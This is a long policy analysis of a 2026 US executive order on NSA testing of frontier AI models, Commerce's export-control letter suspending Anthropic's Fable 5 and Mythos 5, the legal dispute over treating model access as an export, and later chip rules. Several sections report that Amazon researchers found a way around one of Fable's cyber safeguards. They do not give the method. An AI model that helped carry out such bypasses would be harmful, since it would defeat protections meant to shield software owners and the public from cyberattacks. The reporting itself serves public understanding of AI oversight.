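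Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because it let companies take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. That is plausible if the government tests a model while the company is still doing its own final checks. It is less plausible for a model that also has to go through a stage with trusted partners, such as Anthropic's April preview of Claude Mythos, which went to about 150 organisations. Most of the defensive work happens in that stage, and the change didn't affect it.

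### Who leads and who is only consulted

The order divides responsibility among many offices, including the heads of agencies inside larger departments. It refers to the Defense Department as the "Department of War", the administration's name for it.

| Task in the order | Who leads or decides | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Treasury; the NSA, for the Department of War; CISA, for Homeland Security | ONCD, for the White House chief of staff; Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology assistant; Commerce, through NIST's director |
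| Make the determination on covered frontier models | The NSA's director | ONCD, Kratsios, CISA and other Department of War representatives |
| Run the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | ONCD, the NSA and CISA |

Commerce therefore has a right to be consulted about the design of the system. Neither it nor NIST has a named part in the determination, even though CAISI was already testing frontier models for cyber risk before the order. The May draft mentioned only NIST's director. The signed version added the Secretary of Commerce above him, which gave Lutnick a formal place in the process.

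ONCD's formal role looks weak too, since it leads none of these tasks. But it is the only White House office that the leading agencies must consult on all of them, and it represents the chief of staff on the design work. Wiles and Cairncross had also just rescued the order. This probably explains why an office with a consulting role took such a large part in dealing with companies.

Treasury is the least obvious choice of leader, and Bessent's part in reviving the order is one likely reason it was chosen. In early May, he had said that the government's task was "maintaining safety" while letting companies innovate. WIRED reports that the order allowed him to begin exploring talks with China about a similar cross-border arrangement. A lack of new funding may limit what his department can do. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and that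 Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

### Why it matters that the NSA decides

There is a good technical case for having the NSA test models. Its staff know how real cyberattacks work, including much that is classified, and they can compare a model with tools that no company has seen. The government also seems to have wanted more independence from developers. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* (2026) quotes a former federal official as saying that earlier tests by the intelligence community had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected their models to do. Agencies now felt ready to examine models themselves.

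The NSA may want to use the models it judges, which could bias its judgments. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The Congressional Research Service reports that the memorandum directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is useful to an agency that spies on foreign networks, and more useful while nobody else has it. Nothing public suggests that this interest has influenced any of the NSA's judgments, but outsiders would have no way to tell if it had.

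Commerce would probably also have made the designation more openly. For decades, its export rules have included public technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, so that companies could work out their own obligations. De Mooy notes that the government published these figures while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NSA has no comparable practice of publishing thresholds for companies, and the order requires it to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

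Christopher Koopman, the chief executive of the Abundance Institute, said in remarks quoted by Breaking Defense that a developer can't refuse the label even if it refuses to hand over its model, because the NSA makes that decision with a benchmark the developer "can't see or contest". He is right about the legal position but overstates what the NSA can do before a launch. The agency can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can presumably test it like any other customer.

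The order attaches no consequences to the label, but other officials might act on it. If the NSA finds that a model is a dangerous hacking tool, that finding could give the Commerce Secretary grounds to restrict the model. Companies therefore face the same risk as they do with CAISI's tests.

### A finished framework that nobody published

The order gave the agencies two months to turn this outline into a working procedure. De Mooy, writing a few days after the deadline, thought the process had run informally, without published criteria or timelines. By then the administration had restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so companies were negotiating over a system that officials seemed to be using before they had finished designing it.

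On 3 August the White House said the framework was final. CBS News attributed the news to an official (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

The next day White House officials met with staff from leading technology companies to go over the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026), a POLITICO report by Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, later described some of its contents, citing three people who asked for anonymity because the conversations were private. They said the framework would focus on the most advanced products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and wouldn't apply to open-source or open-weight models.

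No official text confirms this exemption, the most important reported detail about the framework. The order doesn't mention it and covers models based on their cyber capability, regardless of how developers distribute them. If the report is accurate, the agencies narrowed the order when they implemented it.

There are practical reasons to exempt open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues point out that they don't yet match the abilities of the best American closed models. Few or none might therefore reach the threshold today. Many also come from Chinese developers, who are unlikely to submit their work to the NSA. But the exemption would be a serious mistake if it continued after open models caught up. Publishing weights is irreversible, so review before release would matter most for an open model with Mythos-like skills.

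The exemption didn't satisfy open-source developers either. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left these developers out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. A small developer might reasonably want to read the rules even if it is supposedly exempt, because it can't otherwise know when the exemption ends, while larger companies that attended the briefing have at least some idea.

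The White House has faced other pressure to release the text. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports that by early September federal agencies had been sued and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was criticising how little they had revealed about their testing. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and Conner described it as unpublished on 13 October. Conner also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AISI, which has tested several American models.

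As of early December, there were no reports that the framework had been published. The order's text is public, but the administration, which says it has completed the framework, has refused to release it. Everything reported about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources.

### Secrecy, discretion and the objections to both

The framework has critics with very different politics. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained in July that the government had evaluated models, kept them off the market and let them return without anyone knowing what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It concluded that the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as proof that the order's voluntary testing programme amounted to preapproval,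 as its author had argued when Trump signed the order.

Part of the complaint is that one agency does too much. The NSA leads the work on the benchmark, its director makes the determination, and the order provides no appeal to anyone else. De Mooy argues that a developer can't meaningfully challenge a decision it doesn't understand, and contrasts this with medicines, aviation and export controls, where companies have basic procedural rights. The consultation list partly addresses the complaint, since ONCD, Kratsios and CISA can all object before the director decides. But they all belong to the same administration, and the developer isn't consulted.

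The objection to the choice of trusted partners seems stronger. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model a month before its competitors can repair its systems and learn to use the product before they do. Lawfare notes that those left out may be less prepared when attackers get similar tools. The Center for American Progress gives a more partisan hypothetical, in which an administration secretly accepts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this, but the order's text would do little to prevent it.

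Other critics think the system requires too little of companies. The Congressional Research Service says it could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, supported the order but told Roll Call that he would make this kind of reporting and monitoring mandatory.

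The case for keeping the benchmark secret is fairly good. A published test would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA considers difficult, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold without making them any safer. Flexibility is also reasonable, because models improve so quickly that a threshold written into a regulation could be out of date within months, and officials facing a new kind of risk may want to learn from a few cases before they fix the rules. Lawfare's contributors, writing about the 90-day draft, accepted that a secret benchmark would let officials favor some companies over others, but still judged the drawbacks acceptable given how serious the cyber threat was.

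These arguments don't justify withholding the whole framework. A foreign intelligence service learns very little from the maximum length of a review, the qualifications for a trusted partner or the name of the official who hears complaints. De Mooy accepts that the benchmark should stay classified but asks for the procedure to be public, which seems right. The administration hasn't publicly explained why it needs to withhold both.

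### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

It became harder to tell who is in charge after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October. Its leaders are Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), which reproduced the post. None of the four comes from Commerce, Treasury or ONCD.

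Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, continue to advise the President on AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". This is close to the reason Trump gave for postponing the order in May, so there is little sign that Clayton took the job to slow companies down.

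Clayton's appointment doesn't appear to have changed the June order. The NSA's director still makes the determination on covered models, and Commerce, Treasury and ONCD keep the roles the order gave them. But Clayton heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, so he can coordinate the agency's work with the officials who negotiate with the companies. The NSA also answers to the Defense Department. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) describes the choice as giving Trump's AI strategy a strong focus on national security. The choice also moves the centre of the system further from Commerce.

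Lutnick still has some role, since he joined the task force's discussion of pre-release testing on 12 November. The White House also handles the Accord through its AI task force, whose members met the signatories on 3 December. Besides the deadlines for auditors and internal controls, the companies said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, CNA reported.

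Clayton's group is to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. Its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the 120-day deadline runs from Trump's announcement. The group is also reviewing how agencies learn about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and can recommend ways to respond under existing government powers.

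## How export control law was used to stop a release

Congress designed the Commerce Department's export powers mainly for goods and know-how that cross a border. Anthropic's customers used its models only over the internet, so the legality of most of Lutnick's letter depends on whether answering a foreign user's question counts as an export.

### How Commerce can bind one company by letter

ECRA covers "dual-use" items, which are commercial goods, software and technology that also have military or intelligence uses. BIS applies the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of controlled items. Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The EAR also cover "reexports" from one foreign country to another and "in-country transfers" within a foreign country.

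An item that isn't on the list can still need a licence if the recipient or the use is dangerous enough. Section 744.22 of the EAR, for example, covers military-intelligence users in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about specific Chinese customers, and keeps them private.

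A separate section of ECRA requires the government to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, through a process that involves several agencies and public notice. The Secretary then controls their export. The Secretary may also use interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, BIS could also have taken the more public step of putting the technology in a holding category called 0Y521, which would have shown every developer what technical features BIS was worried about.

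Sharing technology with a foreign national inside the US can also count as an export. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chipmaking designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to China. A deemed export occurs only when someone "releases" technology or source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

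### What Lutnick ordered

Lutnick signed the letter of 12 June himself and cited both section 744.22 and ECRA's provision on interim controls. The letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, and made no exception for allies.

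The stated danger was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Lutnick gave no evidence for this, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. In August, a group of senators complained in a letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) that the department had cited an undisclosed concern that only later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak.

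Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. Under ECRA, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. If each answer to a foreign user counted as a separate export, a company with millions of users could commit a very large number of violations within hours.

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the ECRA power over emerging technologies that Lutnick cited. That is probably true of interim controls imposed by letter, but not of the whole section, which BIS used in 2022 to publish controls on some chip design software. "Is informed" letters had also been used before, but the target was new. Mayer Brown says that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology,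 or access to a model as an export.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS doesn't need their approval to send a letter requiring a licence. When asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's function. That is hard to reconcile with Transformer's finding that CAISI was only peripherally involved.

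Four House members from both parties had already sent Lutnick a dozen questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked questions that a published rule would normally answer: whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

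### Three users and one switch

Suppose three people were using Fable 5 that evening: a customer in Germany, an Indian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office, and a US citizen in Ohio.

The letter covered the German customer because, on Lutnick's theory, access from Germany was an ordinary export. It covered the engineer because access inside the United States was a deemed export to India. The same engineer could have kept working with a green card, which gives permanent residence. The letter didn't restrict the user in Ohio.

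Anthropic had to tell these people apart quickly. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. But online services don't usually ask new customers for their nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that people can also disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network. The German customer might have appeared to be in Ohio, and a Canadian student might really have lived there. Anthropic could be sure of avoiding a violation only by disconnecting all three users, including the one whose access was legal.

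R Street calls compliance "completely impossible". That was true that evening, but given a few weeks, a company could ask users for passports, much as banks do, and make business customers vouch for their staff. It would lose many users, and it still couldn't stop an American from forwarding an answer to a friend abroad. Anthropic could identify its own foreign employees more easily, but Rozenshtein (2026) noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that excluding them might remove researchers it needed to fix the problem.

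### Whether using a model is an export

The main legal objection is that nothing subject to export controls leaves the company when somebody uses a model online. The user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS itself said that remote access to software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

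Congress seemed to share this view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Lawmakers would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power, although they sometimes legislate only to remove doubt. The bill had not become law as of November.

The deemed-export rule is an even worse fit. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Its regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports. The Harvard essay uses this exclusion to answer an argument Commerce might make, that the possibility of distillation makes access to a model a release. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This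 can copy some of the model's abilities, but an expert can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, and BIS doesn't treat that possibility as a release.

The government's best argument is that a model's answers can themselves be exports. An American company that emailed a working cyberattack tool to a foreign intelligence service would have exported it, and a jailbroken model could write the same tool and send it to the same people. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which arguably covers some of what a model writes. The argument fits Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, because Mythos lacked some of the safeguards that a Fable user would first have had to get around.

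Commerce could then defend the total ban as a precaution, because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign and officials didn't trust its filters to stop the dangerous answers. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes this precautionary approach, in which officials stop the export first and settle the technical dispute afterwards. The paper also notes that a ban limited to China and Russia might not have worked, because a Russian agent can open an account that seems to be in Germany.

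This argument supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick gave. He restricted the models themselves, without specifying particular kinds of answers or the controlled items they might help somebody build. Most of what he blocked was ordinary work such as drafting contracts and fixing spreadsheets. The precaution is also justified only if the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find, but David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable.

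Under the law as it stood in June, the objection looks stronger, at least for ordinary customers. The government's strongest argument concerned the model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export controls. A control on weights could properly cover a foreign engineer who handles them directly in San Francisco, but it wouldn't have applied to the customer in Germany.

Another possible defence for Anthropic was that the EAR exempt software a company has already published widely. The Harvard essay considers this defence plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the main objection. If using Fable 5 reveals nothing about the underlying software, offering it to the public does not seem to count as publishing that software.

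### What a court could review

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the company's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and other statutes.

A customer can't challenge an export decision in the usual way, because ECRA exempts Commerce's export functions from the relevant parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. That act lets judges overturn agency decisions that are arbitrary or that skipped a required procedure. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution, but the first argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company contested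 its place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that BIS maintains. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company couldn't show a clear violation of the statute, which it had to do to win.

Under that test, a challenger needs more than the better reading of "export". The government would argue that no court had decided how the word applies to AI models, so any mistake was far from obvious. It might have more trouble defending its use of the two authorities Lutnick cited. ECRA's emerging-technology provision isn't limited to particular countries, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a statutory process, and Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce didn't follow that process. Section 744.22 requires no such process, but it concerns military intelligence in listed countries, and Germany isn't one of them. A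 judge willing to look closely might have upheld part of the letter and rejected its worldwide reach.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after the talks with Anthropic. The government could then argue that there was nothing left for a court to decide. No ruling on the letter's validity had been reported by early December. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another company with no precedent against doing so.

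A free-speech claim avoids ECRA's limits on judicial review, and courts have protected software under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court agreed with him that source code is protected speech. But it didn't strike down the export rules. It sent the case back, saying judges must also weigh what the code does when run. A panel of another appeals court had gone further in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), ruling that the licensing of encryption code was unconstitutional, partly because officials had too much discretion. That court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

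A model's answers are less clearly anybody's speech. In 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they were. The Supreme Court also deferred heavily to the government on national security in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that threatened to cut off an app with about 170 million American users. But Congress passed that law after long debate, whereas Lutnick sent a private letter without evidence or standards.

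An order that blocked only working attack code would therefore probably survive a free-speech challenge. The June letter was more vulnerable, especially to a claim by the user in Ohio, who has full First Amendment rights but still lost access to the model. The government would reply that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans. Legion also argued that the models count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. As the Harvard essay explains, that protection is in the statute behind Treasury's sanctions, and ECRA has no equivalent.

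### The control on model weights that BIS never enforced

BIS had once written a public rule that covered models, the AI Diffusion Rule, announced on 13 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration. It created control category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), BIS expected to approve applications to export to 18 allies, including Germany, and to refuse most others.

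The rule also divided countries into three groups for chip exports. Allies could buy without limit, while countries under arms embargoes, such as China, faced near-certain refusal. Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power. A country could increase its allocation by making security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

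The Diffusion Rule would have treated the three Fable users differently. It restricted the movement of weights, so the customer in Germany wouldn't have needed a licence to type questions into a chat window. It might have affected the engineer in San Francisco, depending on the exceptions, but only through access to the weights.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026, so the category for model weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Using that category would have meant reviving a policy that his own department had said would stifle innovation, and it would not have restricted customers' use of Fable 5 online.

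### Reaching remote computing through the chips

The rule that removed the weights category came out on 16 November 2026 and took effect three days later. It deals with a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Southeast Asian countries became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips as a result.

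BIS restricted these rentals by putting a condition on chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS looks beyond the direct customer, so renting to a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese company counts too.

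The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A Norwegian data centre could rent 500 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. If it raised the number to 800, it would need permission even though no chip had moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer.

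Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

| | Diffusion Rule | June 12 letter | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Exports of advanced chips and of weights for the largest closed models | Any export of two models, including access by foreign nationals | Chips for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to restricted companies |
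| Who must comply | All exporters | Anthropic | Exporters and data centre operators |
| Countries of concern | Most of the world, with easier terms for 18 allies | All foreign countries | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau, with extra licences for some other destinations |
| Public text | Yes | No, until Bloomberg published the letter | Yes |
| Outcome | BIS never enforced it | Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days | In force since 19 November |

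The November rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because chips are physical goods that BIS has long controlled, but it could still be challenged. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that ECRA supports all of the rule, since BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to the EAR. BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. It now says its 2023 rules already banned some of these rentals, which probably surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice.

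Commerce again skipped the usual notice and comment before acting, citing ECRA, as CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported. But this time the obligations are public, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says companies can comment until 19 January 2027. The rules for models are less clear than before, because the only published category written for model weights is gone and Commerce can still send another company an "is informed" letter.

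### Megaspeed and the loss of trust in Commerce

BIS said in its announcement that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security staff. Agencies don't usually say publicly that someone else wrote their regulations. Officials don't appear to have explained the wording publicly, but WilmerHale reads it as a sign that the administration had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The events of the preceding two weeks make that interpretation very believable.

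The disagreement concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denied it. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* relays a CNN report that American officials disagreed about the evidence, and that the Attorney General said investigators had reached no conclusion.

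Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible smuggling of chips to China, but hadn't put the company on the Entity List. On 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted the listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Three days later BIS announced the rule Treasury had helped write. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list.

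Four unnamed people familiar with the department's enforcement work also accused Lutnick and Kessler of regularly obstructing investigations into suspected chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*. They said frustrated investigators had begun taking cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim of interference "completely false". The New York Times reported that Lutnick had tried to weaken restrictions on AI chips. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* repeats the New York Times' finding that a planned data centre in Malaysia, meant to serve a Chinese technology company, belongs to a client of the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced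 his decisions.

Commerce and the Justice Department defended the investigation in a joint statement on 17 November. They said Commerce had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's site with the Singaporean authorities a month later, before Justice took over the criminal case. A person familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia hadn't intervened. The joint statement is a reasonable answer to the charge that Commerce did nothing, but it doesn't explain why the Entity List decision took so long.

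The contrast with Anthropic is damaging even if the worst accusations are false. Lutnick restricted an American company's models worldwide without an interagency review, while four other agencies reportedly spent months asking his department to restrict a foreign company under investigation for smuggling. The cases involved different powers and evidence, but Commerce controlled both decisions and gave outsiders little explanation for acting quickly in one and slowly in the other.

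Republicans joined the criticism. Senator John Cornyn of Texas told the Financial Times that "heads should roll", according to Singh's *US lawmakers step up pressure on Howard Lutnick as Nvidia row deepens*. A US official told CBS News that Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

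## How Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Lutnick's restrictions on Anthropic lasted from 12 June to 30 June 2026. Anthropic's posts and the letters reporters obtained document the beginning and end of the dispute fairly well. Most of what is public about the talks in between comes from unnamed officials and people close to the company, who contradict each other on important points.

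### Testing and mistrust before the launch

Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme to help owners of important software fix flaws before attackers find them.

Glasswing had already caused friction with the government. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, it began in April with 12 American companies and then added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. The company later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China.

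According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this kind of access a couple of weeks before the June letter. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the telecommunications firm without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. If so, part of the government wanted to restrict Anthropic before anyone had reported a problem with Fable's safeguards.

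The government had also helped test those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, US officials, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total on the testing. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

It is less certain that the government then approved the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government did, according to The Straits Times, and Axios reports Anthropic's claim that it had "explicit approval". In *Investor and Informant*, aicentral makes the weaker claim that Anthropic notified the government several times and nobody objected. Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown mentions only testing, although an approval would have been its best argument. None of these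 accounts names an official who gave approval.

Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the June order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Officials later complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the order. But when Anthropic released both models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the agencies hadn't yet designed the review, so the company had no finished procedure to follow.

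### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers tested Fable after the launch, found a way around a safeguard and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it.

Accounts differ on why Jassy did so. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that he raised the problem on a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report by Cai and Haslett (2026), cites a person who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from Anthropic's rivals.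 Bessent didn't directly oversee AI testing (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026), but he had led the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks.

At least five other companies contacted officials on 11 and 12 June, according to aicentral. Fox Business reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround. Neither outlet names the five, so it's hard to tell whether they confirmed Amazon's finding or just passed on their concerns.

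Bessent met with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials on the morning of 12 June to discuss the model. They then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials said the company told them he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for him around noon and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes.

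Amodei took part in three calls that afternoon with about half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, joined some of them. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a general jailbreak, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

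*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official who later called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that the White House had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat. According to Fox Business's source, the White House made that demand in the first call, so the 90 minutes seem to have been a deadline for withdrawing Fable voluntarily, although Spencer Fane describes them as the time allowed for complying with the letter.

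The two accounts could both be true. According to the times given by Anthropic's side, about four hours passed between Amodei's first call and the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Officials could have spent much of that time pleading with the company, even if the company felt it had received an ultimatum.

The main disagreement is over whether Amodei refused to act. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote the next day that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and he had said no, according to Fortune (2026). People close to Anthropic say the company never refused to fix anything. Amodei disputed the evidence, and Fable was still online when the letter came. Officials may well have taken that as a refusal, though Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a new filter in 90 minutes.

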